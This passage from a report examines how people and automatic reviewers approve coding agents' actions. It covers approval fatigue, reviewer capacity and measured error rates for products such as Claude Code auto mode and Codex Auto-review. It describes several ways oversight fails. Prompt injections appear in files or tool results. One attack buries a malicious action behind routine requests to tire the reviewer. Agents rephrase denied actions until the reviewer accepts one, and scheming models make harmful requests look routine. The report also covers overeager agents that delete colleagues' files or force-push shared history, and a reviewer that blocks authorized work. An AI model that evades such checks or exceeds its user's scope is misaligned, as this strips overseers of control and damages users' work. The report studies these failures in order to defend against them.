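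The 10,000 actions may be spread over several runs. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, one session in a hundred had more than 1,438 actions. Approving 1,438 actions at 16.3 seconds each would take six and a half hours. If 7.2% of them needed approval, as in OpenAI's snapshot, a person would spend about 28 minutes deciding on about 104 requests.

One person may also serve several agents. The share of the reviewer's time that they take up is:

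load = (requests per hour per agent × seconds per decision × number of agents) ÷ 3,600

At a load of 1, the reviewer spends all their time making decisions, so the most agents one person can serve is 3,600 ÷ (requests per hour per agent × seconds per decision). If an agent takes an action every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, and 7.2% of those need approval, it makes about 26 requests an hour. Trębacz and colleagues also describe agents halting "every few minutes" for authorization, and one request every five minutes would be 12 an hour.

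| Requests per hour per agent | Most agents per reviewer at 16.3 seconds | At 33.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 360 (every action) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 26 (7.2% of actions) | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 12 (one every five minutes) | 18 | 9 |

Under per-action approval, one full-time reviewer can't keep up with a single agent working at this speed. The other rows are less comfortable than they look. They are upper limits, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from request to answer is the decision time divided by (1 − load). With 16.3-second decisions, that is 33 seconds at a load of 0.5 and nearly three minutes at 0.9. An agent that stops to wait makes no new requests, so in practice much of the overload would appear as idle agents.

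To keep the load near one half, a reviewer could handle about four agents in the middle row, or two with the slower prompt. Even these figures assume that the reviewer has no other work and stays just as attentive as the requests pile up.

### What attention cannot fix

Waiting for the developer to notice a request often takes longer than the decision itself. In the session with 104 requests, if the developer takes five minutes to notice each one, the agent waits almost nine hours on top of the 28 minutes spent deciding. Dependency-aware holding can let the agent work during some of this time, but a coding task often can't continue until the held command has run. Trębacz and colleagues report that approval prompts often make long background sessions impossible. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the same problem with the product's earlier default, which asked about every file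 write and shell command, so a user couldn't start a large task and walk away.

A prompt can also be accurate but give the reviewer almost no information. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. A command that builds a program may also run code from any outside component the program uses, and that code could read the user's private login key. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports. Effect binding doesn't help here if it covers only the text of the command, because the file that the command runs may have changed since the reviewer last read it.

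A careful reviewer can open the script before approving it, but can't realistically do that in 16 seconds. If one in ten of the 720 requests needed five minutes of reading, the total would rise from 3.3 hours to almost nine. If the script downloads more code when it runs, the reviewer could read the whole script and still not know what they were approving.

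## Approval fatigue: what has been measured

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. Even a reviewer with enough time for every request may stop reading them. This is hard to detect from a harness's records because a careless reviewer and an excellent one can leave nearly identical logs. A low override rate is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 100 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 100 and approves 99% of the total. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous requests refuses about 14 and approves 99.9%. The approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the careless reviewer has let about 86 dangerous actions through. In general:

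approval rate = 1 − (p × c) − ((1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of requests that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer blocks (the catch rate), and f is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer blocks. The log gives the approval rate but not p, c or f.

To measure c, somebody has to plant requests they know to be dangerous and count the refusals.

### One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 testers

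Anthropic ran such a test before it made automatic review the default in Claude Code in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

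The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed |
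|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers added little as a backup to the automatic reviewer (right-hand column). They caught about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both the automatic reviewer and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

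The testers also caught fewer of the planted commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But the testers missed about 83% even at the start, so fatigue within a session explains only the smaller part of the failure.

It is unclear how well the result carries over to developers at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose. Some may have approved a destructive command partly because they thought it could do little harm in a disposable test environment, and not only out of carelessness. But knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful.

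Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment doesn't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads one prompt in seven. An employer could fix the first problem by choosing better reviewers, but not the second. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different testers, some who saw the command early and others who saw it late. Anthropic didn't report the size of each group or whether it assigned the timing at random.

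Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it published the result in the article that announced the new default. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check whether they happened to suit Anthropic's automatic reviewer. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster with coding agents that year, nonetheless found the result on human approval believable. He pointed out that automatic review still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

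With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. Developers working on their own projects would have to be several times more careful than the testers to reach even a 50% catch rate, which is possible but not safe to assume.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Five months earlier, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* called automatic review "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. This advice makes sense only if careful reviewers catch far more than 13.6%, but Anthropic's experiment has no separate figure for them.

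### What people do with real prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. In March it gave a figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that people are inattentive, since most prompts probably concern routine commands. Anthropic contrasts them with the plans Claude presents for approval, which users reject 39% of the time. This is good evidence that people engage with plans. But users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a design they dislike, so the rejection rate is only weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous one.

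Users' settings are stronger evidence, because they show people giving up review altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. About 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Until April 2026, Codex users faced a similar choice between frequent approval and full access, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

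These habits also distort the 97% figure, because once a user clicks "don't ask again", the prompts they would have approved without thinking are no longer counted.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse, dated February 2024 to March 2026, and 105 of them involved a failure of user review. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, so six reports must fall under both. One user switched off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

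These counts don't show how often sessions without approval prompts go wrong, because most of the reports come from issue trackers, where people write about disasters and not about the many sessions that went well. A prompt also might not have prevented the harm in those 80 cases, if reviewers catch as little as the testers did. Zhong and colleagues also found causes in the harness in 218 reports and in the model in 168, so user review was the least common of the three causes.

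Developers' own accounts are consistent with these findings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

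Developers who review an agent's code carefully seem only slightly less likely to approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures for individual types of action ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

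Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than the rest for six of seven types of action. These findings are self-reported, and approving a harmless action without close review is often sensible. Still, they suggest that telling developers about the risks will not by itself make them read prompts.

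### Too many prompts

The term "approval fatigue" suggests that the problem is the number of approvals, and older research gives this some support. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people respond to the same pop-up dialog repeatedly, then changed the text in one of its fields. Among people who saw a plain dialog, the share who responded to the change was about a third as large after heavy repetition as after light repetition. Anthropic's design is similar, and the fall from 17% to 5% is proportionally about the same.

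Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied the question outside the laboratory in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). For three weeks, people saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their phones, and by the end they heeded the warnings substantially less. The same people answered warnings throughout, so differences between early and late participants can't explain the decline, although they might in Anthropic's experiment.

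Medicine has a longer record, because prescribing software has warned doctors about drug interactions and allergies for decades. The review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Overriding an alert lets a prescription go ahead, just as approving an agent's action lets that action go ahead. These rates have the same weakness as Claude Code's 97%, because many of the alerts were probably not worth heeding.

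Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied why clinicians override alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians (*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, 2017). Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same patient visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Total workload made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the months.

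For agents, this suggests that bursts and repeated requests matter more than the length of the working day. A developer who answers 100 varied requests may do better than one who answers 40 near-copies of the same test command. However, the study was observational, and doctors may have more good reasons to override reminders for patients who trigger many of them.

One experiment with agents casts doubt on the idea that fewer prompts bring better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

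| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Approved when asked about an unrequested action |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 40.3% |
| A model passes some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 46.1% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People who got fewer prompts approved more of the unrequested actions. The group that set rules did worst, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then said yes when asked. The experiment doesn't refute approval fatigue, because 18 actions gave people little time to tire. Yan also compared whole designs, which differed in more than the number of prompts. Some of the approvals were probably deliberate, since the unrequested actions were often arguably helpful. When every action needed approval, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it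 announce publicly that the user was traveling.

### Too little information

Reviewers can't judge a command they don't understand, even when they are rested and have only one request to answer. Felt, Ha and colleagues found that this lack of understanding was common among phone users in *Android Permissions* (2012). Only 17% of their participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of those surveyed online could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. If the online sample is typical, few users would have made informed decisions even if they had all paid attention.

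Agents make approval harder because they compose their commands as they go. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which Codex was asked to replace one word in a file. It asked the user to approve a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it for the old and new words. The user could also choose never to be asked about the editing command again, which would grant a much broader permission than the task needed.

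Better information improves decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with simulated office tasks, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with one that laid out the consequences. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. Of these experiments with agents, this one gives the clearest evidence for a single cause, because most of the difference came from changing the prompt's content. It also means that some apparent fatigue is due to poor prompts, which rest won't fix.

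### Too few true dangers

People miss things more often when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping images of other objects, roughly as an airport screener looks for a knife in a bag. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The searchers had learned to give up sooner, often before they had looked long enough to find a tool.

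The effect grows as targets become rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analyzed millions of searches from a phone game about baggage screening. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why people miss rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses are slips. People press "no" out of habit, realize at once that they saw the target, and correct the mistake if they can. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009), using a harder search that resembled luggage screening. They found that people still often missed some types of rare targets when they could correct their answers. If some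 approvals of dangerous commands are also slips, delaying each command for a few seconds would give reviewers time to withdraw their approval. The delay would be easy to build, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who never understood the command.

An approval prompt differs from a bag. The danger in a command is a matter of meaning, and the reviewer has to work out what the command will do in this project, not merely spot a shape. That should make rare dangers harder to catch than rare tools. Three experiments with agents fit the research on rare targets only in part. Reviewers caught by far the smallest share where dangers were rarest, but they caught more when 7 requests in 18 called for refusal than when half did:

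| Experiment | Share of requests that called for refusal | Caught with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, office tasks | Half | 45% |
| Yan, everyday tasks | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

We can't conclude much from the exact order because the three groups of reviewers had different tasks and backgrounds. Yan also described each action in plain language, whereas the professional testers saw raw commands. The low figure for coding could therefore come from rarity, poor information or both.

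The distinction between causes matters because fixing one can make another worse. A longer explanation on every prompt gives the reviewer more information but also more to read. Removing harmless prompts reduces the volume and makes dangerous ones a larger share of those that remain, but it depends on software that can correctly identify the harmless ones. More capable agents may worsen the problem. If an agent makes half as many dangerous proposals as its predecessor, the reviewer sees them less often and may catch a smaller share of them.

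### Models of a tiring reviewer

If attention runs out, sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a guard that scores each action for risk and sends everything above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r depends on the number of requests already seen, ℓ, and on a capacity C:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

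The reviewer catches everything up to C requests. Each further request costs two percentage points, until reliability reaches a floor of 20%. Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions that he had labeled by hand:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
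| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Suppose the reviewer's capacity is 25 requests and the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review. If an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones, it reaches the reviewer as the 45th request, 20 past capacity. The reviewer's reliability has fallen to 60% by that point, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer stays well within capacity and the attack fails.

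Turan says these results follow from an assumed curve and are not findings about people. Two assumptions look especially far from real use. Two thirds of the actions in the set need approval or should never run, so dangers are common. The model's reviewer also starts out perfect and never falls below 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17%.

A rough calculation with the measured rates suggests that asking for approval of fewer actions can still catch more of the dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and that a reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If every action needs approval, the reviewer catches 0.56 dangerous actions on average. If only 50 actions need approval and 8 of them are dangerous, the average rises to 1.36. The smaller set gives the better result as long as it includes at least four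 of the ten dangerous actions. But on average more than eight of the ten still get through, so at these catch rates neither approach provides much protection on its own.

Human review is limited by response time as well as attention. *SARC* (2026) treats requests as a queue and compares the average wait with how long the action can still be reversed. Suppose an agent sends a message that the sender can recall for one minute, and flags it for review at the same moment. At the waiting times calculated earlier for 16-second decisions, a reviewer who is busy half the time would usually answer soon enough, but one who is busy 90% of the time usually would not. *SARC* would have the system deny such an action whenever nobody can answer in time. The analysis uses queueing theory with idealized arrivals and assumes that the reviewer's answer is right.

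A system's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%, so the first needed about a third more review.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

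Most proposed remedies have some support from other fields and very little from people who review agents.

| Remedy | Evidence from other fields | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| A forced pause, or a required response to the content | Tested on pop-up dialogs | Proposed |
| Warnings that change their appearance | Tested on phone permissions | None yet |
| Fewer or less repetitive prompts | Observed in clinics | Modeled; one experiment found no gain |
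| Rest and shifts | Tested on watchkeeping | Proposed |
| Planted tests of reviewers | Tested in visual search | Used to measure reviewers, not yet to improve them |

Changes to the prompt itself have the best support. In the pop-up experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, some dialogs made people wait before dismissing them, and others made people interact with the text that might change. With these designs, repetition caused no statistically significant drop in how many people responded to the change. Vance and colleagues found that compliance with phone warnings fell more slowly when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Either approach would be easy to add to a harness, but both take extra time on every prompt, and a developer can avoid them by bypassing permissions altogether. They are probably worth using only on a few serious requests.

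A limit on the number of prompts is harder to assess. The clinical data support removing repeats, and Turan's model supports a limit, but participants in Yan's experiment decided no better with fewer prompts. A limit also needs a rule for requests that exceed it. If the harness lets those actions through without approval, an attacker only has to use up the limit first. Denying them may stall the agent, but it seems safer for anything irreversible.

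The classic evidence on rest is Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented the decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes enforced breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks for people who oversee agents, but doesn't test them. If rest repairs only the decline within a session, Anthropic's figures suggest that it would bring reviewers back to about 17%.

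In a planted test, the harness occasionally shows the reviewer a false request, blocks it from running, and restores the real request once the reviewer has answered. These tests show whether the other remedies work. Without them, reflexive review can go on long before a failure reveals it, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching consequences to the result. A bank could claim that people approve an agent's every material action only if the approvals are substantive. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the agent would be classed as one that works alone and asks for help, whatever its settings are. The proposal is a working draft with no results so far.

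Such tests might also improve attention, because they make refusals less rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave searchers brief retraining with many targets and full feedback. The searchers then kept to a better standard when targets became rare again. The feedback may be essential, so a harness that plants a false request should probably show the reviewer afterwards whether they caught it.

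Measuring one reviewer's catch rate well takes many requests. If a reviewer catches all 20 of 20 planted requests, we can be 95% confident that their true catch rate is at least 86%. If one request in 50 is planted, those 20 tests take 1,000 requests, or about ten of the long sessions with 104 requests each. A company can get a result much sooner by pooling a team's tests, but the pooled rate doesn't show how well any one reviewer performs.

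Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planted errors, warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to recognize the planted requests, or refuse anything unusual to protect their scores. Refusing anything unusual can be detected as a rise in refusals of harmless requests. To detect whether reviewers have learned to recognize planted requests, someone has to keep inventing new ones that look like the agent's own mistakes.

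## Automatic reviewers in place of a person

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired. Anthropic's reviewer caught 89% of planted commands, however long the session had lasted, while human testers caught 13.6% of the same commands. An automatic reviewer usually recognizes a dangerous command, but it can misjudge whether the user wanted that command because it has only a partial record to judge from.

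### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. It launched as a preview in March 2026 and became generally available in July. Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and it can exist on the developer's own computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent looks through the project and then proposes a command that deletes a batch of branches from the server. In the design that Anthropic describes, each action passes through up to four steps:

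1. The harness applies the user's own rules and a fixed list of safe tools, such as those that read and search files. A narrow rule, such as permission to run a code formatter, still works. The harness sets aside broad rules that would let any program run, including the "python" rules that many users have written.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without review, because the developer can inspect them later in the project's version history.
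3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter answers with a single word, and its instructions tell it to lean toward blocking.
4. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer reads the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. It should block the branch deletion, since the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

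The reviewer's instructions contain more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company and switching off logs. A company can add its own rules and list the servers it trusts. The reviewer treats anything the agent decides to do on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

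### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because an agent trying to finish its task can produce a persuasive justification for a bad action, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier".

The harness also removes the results of tool calls from what the reviewer sees. This guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. If a page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to some address and the agent tries to, the reviewer never reads the page but can still block the action because the user didn't ask for it. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.

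Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request when it also had the explanations and results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Removing tool results can hide information the reviewer needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the job's owner may be named only in the result of an earlier search. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as reviewers in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Even when the user's request spelled out whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations if they couldn't read tool results, and 4% if they could. The experiment involved no attackers, so it measures the drawback of hiding tool results, as Anthropic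 does, but not the benefit.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone further than the user wanted. It also used 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions it blocked | Overeager actions it missed | Data-theft attempts it missed |
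|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release actions but can't catch any that the filter let through. This is why it cuts false alarms but increases misses.

Long runs would hardly be possible with the filter alone, because auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 denials in a session. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 actions at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%.

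The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, but it is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a model to detect too.

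In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but treated the user's consent to something related as consent to the action itself. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for review), and the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user's request didn't cover overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer treated one earlier approval as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

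### OpenAI's and Cursor's versions

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, covers fewer actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to go outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same and only who answers the requests changes. The reviewer reads tool results and the agent's visible updates, both of which Anthropic removes, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up before deciding, but rarely does.

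In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests that reached it and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, so there were 3 interruptions instead of 720. The snapshot doesn't show whether any of the 713 approved requests were harmful. In a separate check, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves, which shows that it rarely blocks actions users would allow. But this check would also count it as correct for agreeing with a user who had approved a request without reading it.

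The evidence on safety comes from synthetic tests:

- Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions.
- It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletion and tampering with data, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those extra misses minor.
- On a harder set of whole runs it scored 96.1%, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any one of its actions.

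Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's reviewer can block a scheming agent's action if the action itself breaks a rule, but it has the same weakness when each action looks harmless.

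Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can open files before it decides, including a script that the proposed command would run. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They don't report a catch rate. During testing, they looked for inconsistent decisions, for example where the reviewer allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times. They usually took this to mean that the instructions were unclear.

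### Later tests

Anthropic's August article has no newer figure to replace the 17% for overeager actions. The 89% comes from planted commands that were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task, which makes confusion about consent less likely. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known examples.

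Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode. The Codex result is stronger evidence. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so changing the mode prevented about two thirds of them. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

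Yang and colleagues published much worse results in November. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code on 128 routine operations tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved it. Across the tasks, the reviewers approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

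Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
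| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger reviewer models did not produce a similar improvement with the original requests. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, but this was because it refused to answer at the reasoning stage, and the harness counts a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, it also blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions.

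A reviewer's failure to apply a rule that nobody told it still matters, because users do leave such rules out, and a person reading the request would often know that the files belong to a colleague. Yang and colleagues took the sentences they added from the answer key, so those sentences were complete and correct, which a busy developer's instructions may not be. The 8% to 26% is therefore probably close to the best these reviewers could do on such tasks without better access to tool results.

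Some of the remaining misses come from how the reviewer weighs authorization against risk. Codex's reviewer rates how well the request authorizes an action and how risky the action is. When the limits were stated, it gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually with a note that the effect was small or reversible. Whether those approvals were mistakes depends on whether the user cares more about permission or damage.

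Like people, automatic reviewers can't tell what a command such as `python3 setup.py` will do from its text alone. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this with a set of tasks in which the harm was hidden in a tool already in the project. With auto mode, 62.7% of those tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for an agent without any approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. They ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so these are not the error rates of Anthropic's product. However, a better model would also be unable to check a file it isn't shown.

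Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. With Caper in place of the built-in reviewer, Claude Code caused harm in 6.9% of the hidden-harm tasks and 10.0% of the broader set. Caper relies on throwing the copy away to undo harm, so it works for files but not for a message that has already left the computer.

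### After a denial

All three products return a denial to the agent and let it continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the run. Codex's denial includes the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

Auto mode originally gave reasons too, but according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" in most sessions. An agent can use a detailed reason to understand what was wrong and find a safer method, but it can also use the reason to rephrase the same action, which may be why Anthropic removed it.

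An agent that keeps retrying a denied action may eventually find a version that the reviewer accepts, so both companies limit the number of denials. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after 3 denials in a row, in addition to its limit of 20 in a session. OpenAI stops the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

These limits help only if somebody is there. In March, auto mode would end an unattended run that reached the limit. Now it only blocks the action, and the agent keeps working. An agent on a scheduled overnight job can therefore keep testing what the reviewer will allow until morning. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter rule for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, under which a flagged attempt ends the task and alerts a person.

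Users can also overrule a denial. In Claude Code, they can retry a blocked action with manual approval. In Codex, they can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks the request again, and company policy may forbid the action even if the user approves it.

### Harm in real sessions

Tests with known answers don't measure how much harm occurs in practice. To study this, Anthropic compared manually approved and auto mode sessions among real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Level 7 is serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved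 sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

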